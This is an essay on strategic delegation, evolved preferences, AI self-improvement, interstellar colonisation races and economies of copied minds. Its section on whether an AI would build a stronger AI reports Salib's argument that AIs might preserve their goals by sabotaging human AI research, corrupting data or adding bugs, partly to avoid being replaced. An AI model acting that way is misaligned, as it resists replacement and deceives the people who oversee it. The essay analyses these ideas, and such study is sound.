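| Neither | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| Only A | 42 | 24 | 34 | 1,008 | 576 |
| Both | 36 | 36 | 28 | 648 | 648 |

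This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B's owner decides without a manager, hiring one raises A's profit from 900 to 1,008. If B's owner has hired a manager, hiring one raises A's profit from 576 to 648. The same holds for B, so both hire and each earns 648, although each would have earned 900 if neither had hired.

A's owner needs the manager because B would not believe a promise to produce 42. Once B had cut its output to 24, A's owner would rather produce 33 and earn 1,089. B would foresee this and not cut so far. The manager changes B's behaviour only because A's owner has given up the decision and B knows it.

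The owners bear the loss, while their customers pay 28 instead of 40. A single owner of both firms would have no rival to pressure into producing less, and so no use for an aggressive manager. That owner would produce 45 units and earn 2,025, but customers would pay 55.

The figure of −8 comes from Fershtman and Judd's model, in which owners pay managers for a mixture of profit, with weight α, and sales revenue, with weight 1 − α. Costs enter only through profit, so the manager acts as if the unit cost were α times its real value. In the example α is −0.8, so the owner rewards revenue and penalises profit. Against a rival who decides alone, the best instruction would be −12.5, which would earn 1,012.5. But if each owner responds to the other's choice of manager, both end up at −8, where neither gains by changing the instruction.

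A monopolist in this model wants a manager who simply maximises profit, and each owner in a very large market wants nearly the same. With the demand and cost used here, the gap between the real unit cost and the one the manager is told to use settles at 18 for two or three firms, about 8 for ten, and less than 1 for a hundred. With a hundred firms, competition has already pushed the price almost down to cost, and a much more aggressive manager would push it below cost. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström predict almost the opposite for AGIs in extreme competition, where many rivals push each agent to give up nearly all of its goal. Their agents change to win allies and survive, whereas these managers are useful only for making rivals retreat. The strength of the pressure therefore depends on more than the number of rivals.

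### When a softer manager is better

The lesson also changes if the firms set prices instead of quantities. Suppose their products differ somewhat, and each firm sells 76 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Each unit again costs 10. Owners who set prices themselves charge 32 and earn 968 each. If one owner hires a manager who acts as if the unit cost were 13, that firm charges more and its rival raises its price in response. The owner who hired the manager then earns about 972, and the rival earns about 1,004. If both hire such managers, both charge 34 and earn 1,008.

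When firms compete on price, hiring a manager is again profitable whatever the rival does, but it leaves both owners better off. Fershtman and Judd attribute the difference to how rivals respond. When firms choose quantities, a firm that expects its rival to produce more will produce less, so an owner gains by looking aggressive. When they choose prices, a firm that expects its rival to charge more will also charge more, so an owner gains by looking gentle. Sklivas also found that delegation moves firms that choose quantities towards perfect competition and firms that choose prices towards collusion.

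Even this difference between price and quantity competition depends on what owners can put in a contract. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, show that if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether the managers set prices or quantities. With linear demand and constant costs, owners have enough control if they can base a manager's incentives on both the firm's own profit and its rival's. Fershtman and Judd had excluded such contracts, partly because paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal.

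Some contracts can prevent the dilemma. If A's owner bound the manager to produce exactly 30 units whatever happened, B would gain nothing from an aggressive manager, because A would not cut its output. Both owners could do this and earn 900 each. Fershtman and Judd accept that this would be the natural outcome if owners knew everything in advance. But they assume that owners are uncertain about demand or costs and so want managers who can respond to conditions. Such managers can also respond to a rival. Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, find that when managers bargain with owners over their contracts, owners may end up with managers who maximise profit, which also removes the dilemma.

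Evidence from real firms gives the theory little support. In *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, Chopin tested whether executives' pay varied with sales and profits as this kind of model predicts, and the results did not confirm the prediction. The effects differed a lot between firms and industries, though most firms rewarded managers for higher profits. Owners also choose pay schemes for many other reasons, such as getting managers to work hard, so strategic motives could be present but hard to detect.

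### Instructions that rivals cannot see

A's owner profits from the aggressive manager only because B knows about the instructions. If B cannot see them and expects A to produce 30, B also produces 30. A manager who acts as if the unit cost were −8 would then produce 39, and A's owner would earn 819 instead of 900. Because secret instructions of this kind would lower her profit, B has little reason to believe A's owner if she merely claims to have given them.

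Fershtman and Judd suggest that managers who meet repeatedly would learn each other's incentives, and that owners would want them to. This seems reasonable for supermarkets, but less reasonable for a contest that happens only once.

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) finds that a contract outsiders cannot observe does not commit anyone if the owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between them. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. Owners may have to reward a manager in a certain way to encourage effort or share risk, and rivals who understand this can predict how the manager will behave without seeing the contract. Secrecy therefore removes the purely strategic reason for hiring an aggressive manager, but a rival may still back down if the owner had another reason to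 make the manager aggressive.

### When selection chooses the preferences

*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) applies the idea to preferences that nobody chooses. In its model, members of a large population meet in pairs and play a game. Each does what seems best by its own preferences, which may differ from its actual payoff because of a bias such as altruism, spite or overconfidence. Types with higher actual payoffs then become more common, perhaps because they have more children or because others imitate them. The bias plays the same role as the manager's instructions, but no owner with different goals sets it.

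The main theorem of *What to Maximize If You Must* is that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias raises its holder's actual payoff. As a result, selection does not lead to a population of pure payoff maximisers. The paper first appeared as a working paper, and the published version (2007) reaches the same conclusion.

A small bias can benefit its holder because the direct loss is very small, while the gain from how others respond can be much larger. In the game with firms A and B, suppose A acts as if the unit cost were 9. A loses only 0.25 if B keeps producing 30, but gains almost 10 if B sees the bias and adjusts.

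The theorem does not imply that selection favours ruthlessness. In games where a little spite helps, a little altruism hurts, and in other games the reverse is true. The proof requires players who can vary their behaviour smoothly and an equilibrium with no others arbitrarily close to it. These conditions exclude many repeated games, where a reputation might be most useful.

Heifetz and colleagues analyze an example in which players overestimate or underestimate the return on their own output. The example can be made arbitrarily close to the game with A and B. In that limit, selection leads the population to settle on players who overestimate the return on each unit by 18. These players behave exactly like managers who think a unit costs −8, and they end up with the same poor outcome of 648 each, even though nobody hired or instructed them.

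The result depends on players seeing each other's preferences, though not in every encounter. If they see them in only half, the bias settles at about 9.5, and if they never do, it falls to zero. Heifetz and colleagues also let players disguise their preferences in exchange for a lower payoff. If the reduction is the square of the gap between the real bias and the displayed one, the population ends up with a real bias of about 14.7 and a displayed bias of about 18.4. Everyone looks more aggressive than they are, though others allow for the exaggeration when they respond.

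Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) find in *Evolution of Preferences* that when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. This seems to conflict with the example from Heifetz and colleagues, where players earn 648 each although 900 is possible. The results differ mostly because of which preferences can arise. In the example, a type is a single number, so no type can treat its own kind differently from everyone else. If a new type could produce 36 units against the existing players but only 22.5 against its own kind, it would earn 648 from the existing players, as they do from one another, and 1,012.5 from its own kind, so it would spread.

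*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* makes a similar argument against earlier models in which selection sustains inefficient preferences. Mutants can copy the established behaviour when they meet ordinary players and cooperate when they meet each other. But such strategies may take more resources to learn and carry out, as larger brains need more energy, and this could keep the simpler preferences in place. It is unclear how much this would protect a simple goal among artificial agents, which may be able to recognise one another easily.

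Dekel and colleagues find that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its actual payoffs. In the quantity game, each player would produce 30 units and earn 900. Secrecy would leave every player better off than partly visible biases do, even though each player gains from showing a bias that others respect.

### Delegating and abdicating

The owners in these models give up very little. They pay the manager a competitive wage and keep the rest of the profit, however little the manager cares about profit. When the contract ends, they can hire someone less aggressive. By contrast, an agent that permanently hands its power to a successor may lose both the gains and the chance to change its mind.

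The difference is large enough to reverse the result. Suppose A's manager could take over the firm permanently and would spend only a share *s* of the profit on what the owner wanted. If B's owner still decides alone, the handover is worth 1,008 × *s* to A's owner, compared with 900 for staying in charge, so A's owner gains only if *s* is above 89 percent. If B already has an aggressive manager, the comparison is between 648 × *s* and 576, and the threshold is almost the same. If A's manager diverted an eighth of the profit, A's owner would lose from the handover in both cases.

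B's aggressive manager leaves A's owner with 576, which is unpleasant but survivable. If refusing to hand over power would instead let a rival's successor take everything, A's owner should hand power to almost any successor, just as a defeated military system should accept almost any new goal.

The owner's power to dismiss the manager is also a weakness. If A's owner could overrule the manager at any time, she would do so as soon as B had cut its output to 24. B would expect this and so would not make the cut. The manager therefore has to be secure in the job during the contest and removable afterwards. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners seldom alter contracts, and contract law helps owners to arrange this. An agent with no courts to enforce its contracts may have to choose between a delegate it can recall, who would not deter rivals, and one it cannot recall, who may keep the power.

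### Would an AI build a stronger AI?

An AI that could build a more capable AI would face a severe form of this choice, because it might be unable to dismiss the new system. Many theorists have assumed that it would build the system anyway. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

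The law professor Peter Salib disagrees. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are also reasons for an AI to fear one. Its successor might have different goals, would be better at pursuing them, and might treat its maker as a competitor or an obstacle. (Salib means "fear" loosely: the AI only has to act as if it were afraid.)

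Giving the successor the same goal is difficult. Suppose an AI's training rewards it only for the paperclips it makes itself. If it builds a better system and rewards that system only for its own paperclips, the two will compete for steel. The AI could try to avoid this by tying both systems to one shared measure of success, such as the total number of paperclips they make. But an AI may not have learned to want what its training measured. It might instead value bending metal into paperclips, because bending earned rewards in training. A more capable successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster and learn to value casting. It would then raise the total by replacing the bending that the first AI values.

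Salib supports this with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though the extra keys were worthless. It had apparently come to value keys in themselves. In a modern system, goals of this kind are spread across billions of parameters, so an AI might not be able to locate its own goal precisely enough to copy it into a new design.

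The argument seems strongest for an AI that trains a new system from scratch. Moving to faster chips would leave an AI's goal mostly unchanged, and Salib accepts that this is less risky, though he thinks a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. Improving in small steps does not fully solve the problem either, because, as Salib points out, an AI whose goals had drifted would not want to restore the old ones.

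Whether an AI would hesitate to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the danger in doing so, and to make a successor share its goals. Salib expects it to see the danger first, since most people can follow the argument but very few can advance the state of the art in AI. He expects the ability to pass on goals to come last, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable one with the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability until someone worked out how to pass on goals, "at least if AIs have their way".

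AIs that want to avoid improving themselves in order to preserve their goals may not have a choice. According to a reply in the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively …*, once AIs can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it, and this has already started in some ways. The prediction that AIs will hold back also faces a selection problem, because if some AIs care about preserving their goals and others do not, the indifferent ones will improve themselves first.

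#### Fear of rivals

Rivals could also make a cautious AI go ahead. Salib compares this to an arms race, and notes that it may be either a prisoner's dilemma or a "stag hunt", a game in which each player is content to hold back as long as they trust the others to do so.

A simple model shows when each applies. Suppose two equally strong AIs must each decide whether to build a successor. If neither does, each keeps half of the available resources. If only one does, its successor takes everything. If both do, each successor takes half. Let *s* be the chance that a successor shares its builder's goal, and suppose the builder gets nothing if the successor doesn't share it.

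An AI that is sure its rival will hold back compares *s* with a half. If *s* is above 50 percent, it should build, and the two AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *s* is lower, it should hold back. But an AI that is sure its rival will build gets nothing by holding back, so it should build however small *s* is. In general, if *r* is the chance that the rival builds, building pays when

*s* > (1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*).

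If the AI thinks its rival is as likely to build as not, a 33 percent chance of a faithful successor is enough to justify building one, and if it is 90 percent sure the rival will build, about 9 percent is enough. Fear of rivals can therefore override the hesitation Salib describes, even when the AI thinks its successor will probably betray it. Both AIs would still be better off if neither built anything. Without a rival, holding back would be worth everything and building would be worth only *s*, so this reason to gamble would disappear.

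Salib is fairly hopeful that AIs could agree to hold back, because the first AIs able to improve themselves would be few, some might be copies of one another, and they might be able to inspect each other's code. The last point is in tension with the rest of his argument, since an AI that cannot read its own goals well enough to pass them on will probably struggle to read a rival's. He acknowledges in a footnote that making code comprehensible to another AI may be hard. An AI might still be able to check something simpler, such as whether a rival is using enough computing power to train a successor.

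The agreement would also have to cover people, who could build a stronger AI themselves. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, and that they would have an extra motive because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. The same motive could lead an AI to build its own successor. If it expects its makers to replace it soon, it has little to lose by doing so, and it might prefer a successor that shares only part of its goal to one that somebody else designs.

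## The race to settle space

An agent that wants the resources of other stars has to rely on successors, and it will usually have no way to dismiss them. A radio message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled such successors racing one another outwards from star to star. He concluded that those at the frontier would eventually care mainly about staying there, whatever the people who sent the first ships had wanted.

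The race could cause two different losses. Competitors may use up resources to travel faster, which leaves less for everyone. Resources may also go to agents whose goals differ from those of the people who started the race. Either loss can happen without the other. Two rivals with the same goal could waste half a galaxy's resources racing each other, and a ruthless coloniser could take a galaxy from a gentle one without wasting any of it.

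### Oases and seeds

Hanson treats space as a desert with scattered "oases" of useful resources, such as stars. A civilisation sends a "seed" to an oasis, where it grows into a colony that sends more seeds to oases further out. Hanson assumes that everyone has the same technology and that it has stopped improving.

Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so whoever lands first at an oasis gets it. He thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that colonists' values either vary from the start or can change along the way, and that colonies are free to act on them. The colonists must also expand for long enough, without meeting another civilisation, for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

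The model is built around *G*, the number of surviving seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region:

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

- *R* is the resources the colony has when it launches, after paying for its launch equipment. It rises the longer the colony waits.
- *C* is the cost of launching one more seed, which depends on how fast and how tough the seed is.
- *A* is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one of them, on average, to survive the flight. It rises with distance.

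Suppose a colony has 10,000 units of resources after growing for 50 years. Each seed requires 10 units, so the colony can launch 1,000 seeds. They fly at half the speed of light, and nine in ten fail in every 5 light-years of flight. The colony can choose how far to send them.

| Distance flown | *A* | *G* | Years from one landing to the next | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
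| 10 light-years | 100 | 10 | 70 | 14% |
| 15 light-years | 1,000 | 1 | 80 | 19% |
| 20 light-years | 10,000 | 0.1 | 90 | 22% |

Colonists who fly 10 light-years at a time multiply tenfold in each generation but advance slowly. Those who fly 20 advance faster, but each generation is a tenth the size of the last, so they soon die out. Flying 15 light-years at a time gives the fastest advance that colonists can sustain.

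Hanson's general condition is that colonists at the leading edge maximise *x*/*T* subject to *G* ≥ 1, where *x* is the distance from one landing to the next, *T* is the time between landings, and *G* is the number of seeds from each oasis that survive to found a colony. Colonists can vary how long they wait, how far and how fast their seeds fly, and how tough the seeds are. If *G* were above 1 at the frontier, some colonists could leave slightly earlier or fly slightly further and still replace themselves, and their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until *G* falls to 1, so at a stable frontier only one seed from each oasis (one in 1,000 in the example) survives to found a colony.

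### Why the founders' wishes stop mattering

The leading-edge condition does not include what the colonists want. Suppose some colonists in the example spend a tenth of their resources on music. They can launch only 900 seeds, so they must fly 14.8 light-years at a time to maintain their numbers, and they advance about 1 percent more slowly. By the time the frontier has crossed 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, they are about 960 light-years behind it. Others have already claimed the oases there, so these colonists have lost the resources to pursue their goal, even though they still hold it.

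If values can change, starting with only music lovers doesn't help much. Sooner or later a colony somewhere will lose interest in music, and its descendants will take over the frontier.

The same example shows how the race can waste resources. The frontier colonists spend the last tenth of their resources to go 1 percent faster. If they all saved nine-tenths and flew 10 light-years at a time, the frontier would advance only 24 percent more slowly. They might all prefer that, but a colony that did it alone would lose its place at the frontier.

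If seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, halving that rate reduces the number a colony must launch to its square root. Hanson calculates that a million seeds that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough, are therefore worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. A colony that would otherwise need a trillion seeds should be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each seed that is twice as tough.

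Colonists also fall behind through bad luck. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they will chase the frontier instead of staying to build a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

The first colonists could leave most of the resources in space unused. Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, and in particular why so much in space seems to go to waste. He cites a survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun, which found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1 percent of the light from each. Colonists in a hurry might ignore most starlight because large engineering projects take too long to produce benefits. Hanson adds that a slower wave of colonists with quite different preferences could come through later and use what the first wave had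 left. So even in his model, the race may leave a great deal for other goals.

### Colonists who stay behind

Some colonists might also stop competing. In his 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson applies the model to humanity's descendants a million years from now. He estimates at least a 5 percent chance that its assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of those descendants, which he considers good for a forecast that far ahead.

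Life at the frontier in this scenario is as hard as it is for most wild animals. Selection there works only weakly against leaving colonists behind, so a lineage can stay competitive at the frontier for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who settle at oases far behind it. Those colonists can develop their own oasis and then resettle abandoned ones nearby.

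This matters a lot for the displacement of goals, because most of the colonised universe will eventually be far behind the frontier. What happens there depends mainly on which colonists stayed behind and what they wanted. Hanson thinks their strategies could be somewhat arbitrary, since selection for speed has little effect on them. The colonists who win the race may therefore have different values from those who end up holding most of the settled space.

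This argument requires that settlers can hold what they have. Hanson assumes that defenders have a natural advantage, meaning that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take far more resources than the invaders could gain. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) adds that a colony able to turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources before an invader took them. The invader would then have spent resources on the attack and gained nothing.

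Neither argument rules out attacks. Hanson allows that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis using few resources. Sandberg's threat would not deter an invader who wanted something other than resources, and an invader who only wanted the colony gone might even welcome the threat.

### Expanding first and spending later

Selection at the frontier favours colonists who behave as if they had locust-like values, meaning a final goal of growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. But colonists with other final goals can also behave this way for a while. One reply to Hanson is that colonists who want to fill the universe with happy lives could expand just as fast until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then start spending resources on happiness. The essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* discusses the general version of this idea.

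The patient colonists have to carry instructions that locusts don't need. Suppose these instructions add one part in a billion to a probe's stored data, and that data storage makes up a thousandth of its mass. The probe is then heavier by one part in a trillion. If its speed falls in the same proportion, it loses

10,000,000,000 light-years × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.01 light-years

over a journey of 10 billion light-years. At close to the speed of light, it would arrive less than four days late. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would matter far more than this. The music lovers lost ground because they spent a tenth of their resources at every stop, whereas these colonists spend nothing on their goal until the race is over.

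A speed difference of one trillionth would make little difference to the race, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch them. Sandberg puts the limit for travel at the speed of light at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. Over that distance, the slower civilisation would fall behind by only 0.015 light-years. Without expansion, in an infinite universe full of unclaimed stars, the gap would eventually matter. If the two civilisations started 10 light-years apart, the faster one would gain 10 light-years on the other after travelling 10 trillion, and in the end it could surround the slower one.

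They also have to keep the same goal over a very long time. Living things accumulate mutations, but a probe can carry several copies of its instructions and compare them. If it has three copies, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular place, the chance that two or more are wrong there is about three in a trillion. Error correction of this kind could make accidental goal changes very rare. It would do nothing about rivals who had locust-like values from the start, and it might not help if colonists deliberately redesigned their own minds.

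The plan also requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Colonists must pass up happiness for billions of years, and any who give in early will fall behind. People would probably find this unbearable. A probe programmed to wait might do so easily, but its designers would need to get its goal right before launch, because they could not catch up with it afterwards.

As the unclaimed oases run out, patient colonists gain less from extra speed, so they have less reason to keep burning resources for it. Those who reach the last oasis have no reason to burn it, though locusts would do so anyway. If the two sides had split the reachable universe evenly, the patient side's goal would have survived with half of the territory, minus whatever that side had used up in the race.

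### How much would the race waste?

A simple contest, which has come up in arguments about Hanson's model, suggests that this waste could be large. Two sides each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Side A burns an amount *a* of its holdings on colonisation and side B burns *b*. Each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it burns. A therefore ends up with

0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

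A gains by burning slightly more as long as this wins it more of the second galaxy than it uses up of the first. A's share rises at a rate of *b*/(*a* + *b*)², so A should stop when this equals 1. B faces the same choice, so *a* and *b* are equal, and the condition becomes 1/(4*a*) = 1. Each side therefore burns 0.25, half of its holdings.

They then split the second galaxy evenly, and each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split it without a race, each would have had one full galaxy. Neither competitor has gained on the other, but the race has burned a quarter of the two galaxies. With ten equal competitors, each burns 90 percent of its holdings, which is 45 percent of the two galaxies in total. A single owner of the first galaxy would need to burn almost nothing.

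If B is a locust, the contest displaces A's goal as well. B doesn't value keeping anything, so it burns its whole 0.5. A does best in this one race by burning about 0.21. It then wins 29 percent of the second galaxy and ends up with 0.59, while B has 0.71 to burn in the next race. A could stay level by burning all of its 0.5, but it would then end up with only 0.5. A patient side has to keep making that sacrifice as long as there are more galaxies to win.

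#### Whether more resources would help

These results assume that whoever burns twice as much wins twice as much. If the shares instead depend on *a* and *b* raised to some power *k*, the same calculation shows each side burning *k*/4. If *k* is 0.01, doubling spending improves a side's odds by only 0.7 percent, and each side burns half a percent of its holdings.

The share of resources wasted also depends on the size of the prize. If two sides start with half a solar system each and race for a galaxy of 10 billion stars, each will use up everything it has, but together they will lose only about one ten-billionth of the total. In this model, two equal sides can never lose more than a third of the total in one race, and they lose that much only when the prize is twice what they already hold together. Heavy waste over the long run would require a series of races, each for a prize comparable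 to what the colonists already held.

Hanson never estimates what fraction of resources the race would destroy. His model is compatible with heavy waste, but also with a loss of less than a millionth. Suppose colonists used all the starlight in a galaxy during a race lasting 100,000 years. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so they would have used about 0.001 percent of its lifetime output. They could use far more if they could convert a star's mass into energy quickly, perhaps with small black holes, but nobody knows whether that is practical.

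#### The price of speed

Relativity means that going faster takes increasingly more energy. A probe travelling at 99.9 percent of the speed of light needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one travelling at 99 percent, and arrives 910 years sooner on a journey of 100,000 light-years. Going up to 99.99 percent more than triples the energy again and saves another 90 years.

Ninety years is a very small part of the journey, but it could still decide who gets the star, because the first to arrive takes all of it. If using more energy always meant arriving slightly earlier, rivals might keep using more.

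Sandberg argues that using more energy would eventually stop making probes faster. A fast probe that hits a large enough grain of dust will explode, and interstellar gas strikes it like a beam of high-energy protons. Heavier shields help, but other technical problems probably set some limit on speed. Two rivals who have reached that limit can't outrun each other, however much energy they have.

Travelling near the speed of light also takes little energy by the standards of a large civilisation. On Sandberg's figures, if colonists could convert matter perfectly into energy, one solar system would provide enough to send about 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of the 10<sup>15</sup> stars in a supercluster at 96 percent of the speed of light. This is a very strong reason to doubt that travelling fast would by itself use up much of the universe.

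Sandberg allows two exceptions in which sending very large numbers of probes might make sense. Colonists might need them if nearly all would fail on the way. Rivals at the speed limit might also send extra probes because each adds a small chance of arriving first. The second exception is close to the simple contest, because a side that sends twice as many probes would have roughly twice the chance of winning. So the argument that competition would cause heavy waste seems much stronger if competitors can gain by sending more probes than if they can gain only by sending faster ones.

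Resources might also go to waste after the race. Sandberg and colleagues argued in earlier work that most of the value of resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. If they are right, a conflict that led colonists to use their resources early would matter far more than the fuel they spent on travel. The figure depends on how agents will turn resources into something they value, so it is much less certain than estimates of the energy needed to launch a probe.

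### How many generations would there be?

Whether the race displaces goals depends on how often colonists stop. In the example with 15-light-year flights, crossing the Milky Way takes about 6,700 generations, which leaves plenty of time for values to change and for faster lineages to pull ahead. But it may be possible, and more efficient, to reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, leaving hardly any intermediate colonies where selection could act.

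Sandberg contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range probes. In an earlier paper, he and Stuart Armstrong described how a civilisation could use a small part of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would build others to settle the stars around it. The plan involves few generations of probes, although they did not design it to win a race.

Probes travelling between galaxies have more reason to stop, because the expansion of the universe gradually reduces a coasting probe's progress, and a probe that pauses to accelerate again can go further. According to Sandberg, a probe launched once at half the speed of light can reach 1.24 billion parsecs, while one that stops every billion years can reach 2.31 billion. Colonists might change their goals or launch competing probes at these stops. But with stops a billion years apart, selection would still have far fewer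 generations to act on than it has among Hanson's colonists.

#### When the richer side wins

A race with few generations can still displace goals, because the competitors may start with different resources. Sandberg considers two groups that set out from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans. The richer group can send slightly faster probes of the same weight to all of the poorer group's targets. It then gets everything, even if its initial advantage was small. The richer group's values prevail, whatever they are, and they may be gentler than the poorer group's.

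The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, keep its plans secret or choose destinations at random. It might also gain from a better plan. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends its probes straight to a destination 200 light-years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A second group can reach only 55 percent of the speed of light, so a direct flight would take it 361 years. If it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can launch a faster probe and arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it must spend more than 7 years gathering, but no more than 40. The first group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars before heading further out.

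The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that a race to launch probes would put people who want to think for longer at a disadvantage, perhaps because they want to decide what they value or make sure their probes will not do something terrible. Less cautious rivals would launch sooner. If both sides' probes fly equally fast, a rival who launches a year earlier will reach every destination a year earlier.

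Sandberg's calculations suggest that a short delay need not be fatal if the people who wait can use the time to improve their technology. A faster probe overtakes a slower one when the time it saves in flight is longer than the delay:

*L* × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*

Here *L* is the distance, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the slower and faster speeds, and *d* is the delay. For a journey of a billion light-years close to the speed of light, a speed advantage of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. A year matters much more for nearby stars, and the group that claims those first can use them to reach distant ones. Once technology stops improving, waiting no longer makes a faster journey possible.

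Greenblatt is less worried about locusts burning most of the universe. He thinks there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that conflict in space mostly favours defenders, so he estimates that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. The estimate is a personal judgement, but it fits Hanson's emphasis on defence. If settlers can hold what they claim, locusts can take unclaimed oases but not those that others have already settled.

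### Agreeing on rules before launch

A power that controlled Earth before the race began could prevent much of the waste by dividing up the stars in advance. It could also choose the first colonists' goals. Making this arrangement last would be difficult. Hanson imagines a strong central government that keeps all colonists to nearly the same standard personality for a million years. Each colonist would have to prevent deviations in their neighbours, descendants and future self. Colonisation would be slow if they all wanted it to be.

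Hanson thinks the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonisation becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating rapidly, central powers there can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks the rules, but this becomes harder as growth slows. Once enough colonists with different personalities are moving away quickly enough, the centre can no longer use threats and rewards to control what happens at the frontier.

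Local cooperation might still emerge without a central power. Hanson suggests that an intense race could favour groups of related colonists who keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Members of such a group would waste less on competing with each other, though they would still compete with other groups at their borders. Selection would favour their cooperation only as far as it helped them expand, and this cooperation would not restore the goals of the people who sent the first seeds.

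Sandberg expects much less waste from the race itself, but agrees that colonists lose the ability to enforce coordination as they spread over large distances. He warns that major waste could follow if they lose contact before setting good ground rules. A government that wanted to protect its goals would therefore have to design colonists that keep to the rules after it can no longer punish them.

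## An economy of copied minds

Hanson's colonists need decades to produce a new generation. A mind running as software could copy itself in minutes, so selection could greatly change which goals are common on Earth before anyone reached another star.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines researchers who can scan a human brain, model how each small part responds to its neighbours, and run the whole model on a computer. They would not need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing why it works. Hanson calls the result an upload, and in later work an "em", short for emulation. An em would behave like the person it came from and could do the same job. It would also be easy to copy, and a copy of an experienced lawyer would have the same skills and could start work at once.

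Hanson thought brain emulation might arrive before anyone built human-level AI from scratch. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, so that order now looks unlikely. But most of the economic argument applies to any productive minds that are cheap to copy. The main difference is that emulations would start with human values, while other software might not.

### Why wages fall

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer deciding whether to make a copy of herself. She will do so if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends partly on what it can earn. If wages are high enough, she may do so even if the copy has to borrow the money for its own computer. She would refuse below some minimum income, and her copies have the same minimum because they think as she does. So she and her copies keep making more copies until lawyers' wages fall to that level. A few people like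 her are enough to lower wages for the whole profession. Many of the other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of her.

Copying stops when almost no capable person thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage, or when a lower wage would no longer cover the cost of staying productive. With today's values it would stop fairly early, since few people would work for bare subsistence. Hanson expects it to continue because the people willing to accept the lowest wages make the most copies, so unwillingness to work for so little becomes rare.

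*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) estimates that once companies have scanned about a thousand people who compete for jobs, and have found about a thousand useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. The prediction assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another, according to a passage from the book quoted in Bryan Caplan's review for Econlib. The passage also predicts that talent would earn little extra, because the best lawyer is as easy to copy as the worst. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

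These workers would be poor, though they could live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger or illness. They might work 12 hours of every day they experienced and have little money left after paying for their hardware.

### Which minds multiply

Suppose it costs 100 a month to run a mind and another 100 to set up a new copy. Ada's copies spend 20 a month on music, while Ben's spend nothing beyond their running costs. All of them spend whatever is left on making more copies.

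| Monthly wage | Surplus per copy of Ada | Surplus per copy of Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 | 50 |
| 120 | 0 | 20 |
| 110 | −10 | 10 |
| 100 | −20 | 0 |

A new copy costs 100, so a surplus of 30 means growth of 30 percent a month. If there are 1,000 copies of Ada and 10 of Ben, then after a year at a wage of 150 there are about 23,300 of Ada and 1,300 of Ben. If the wage then falls to 120, Ada stops multiplying, and Ben overtakes her 16 months later. If it falls further, Ada's copies can no longer afford both music and hardware.

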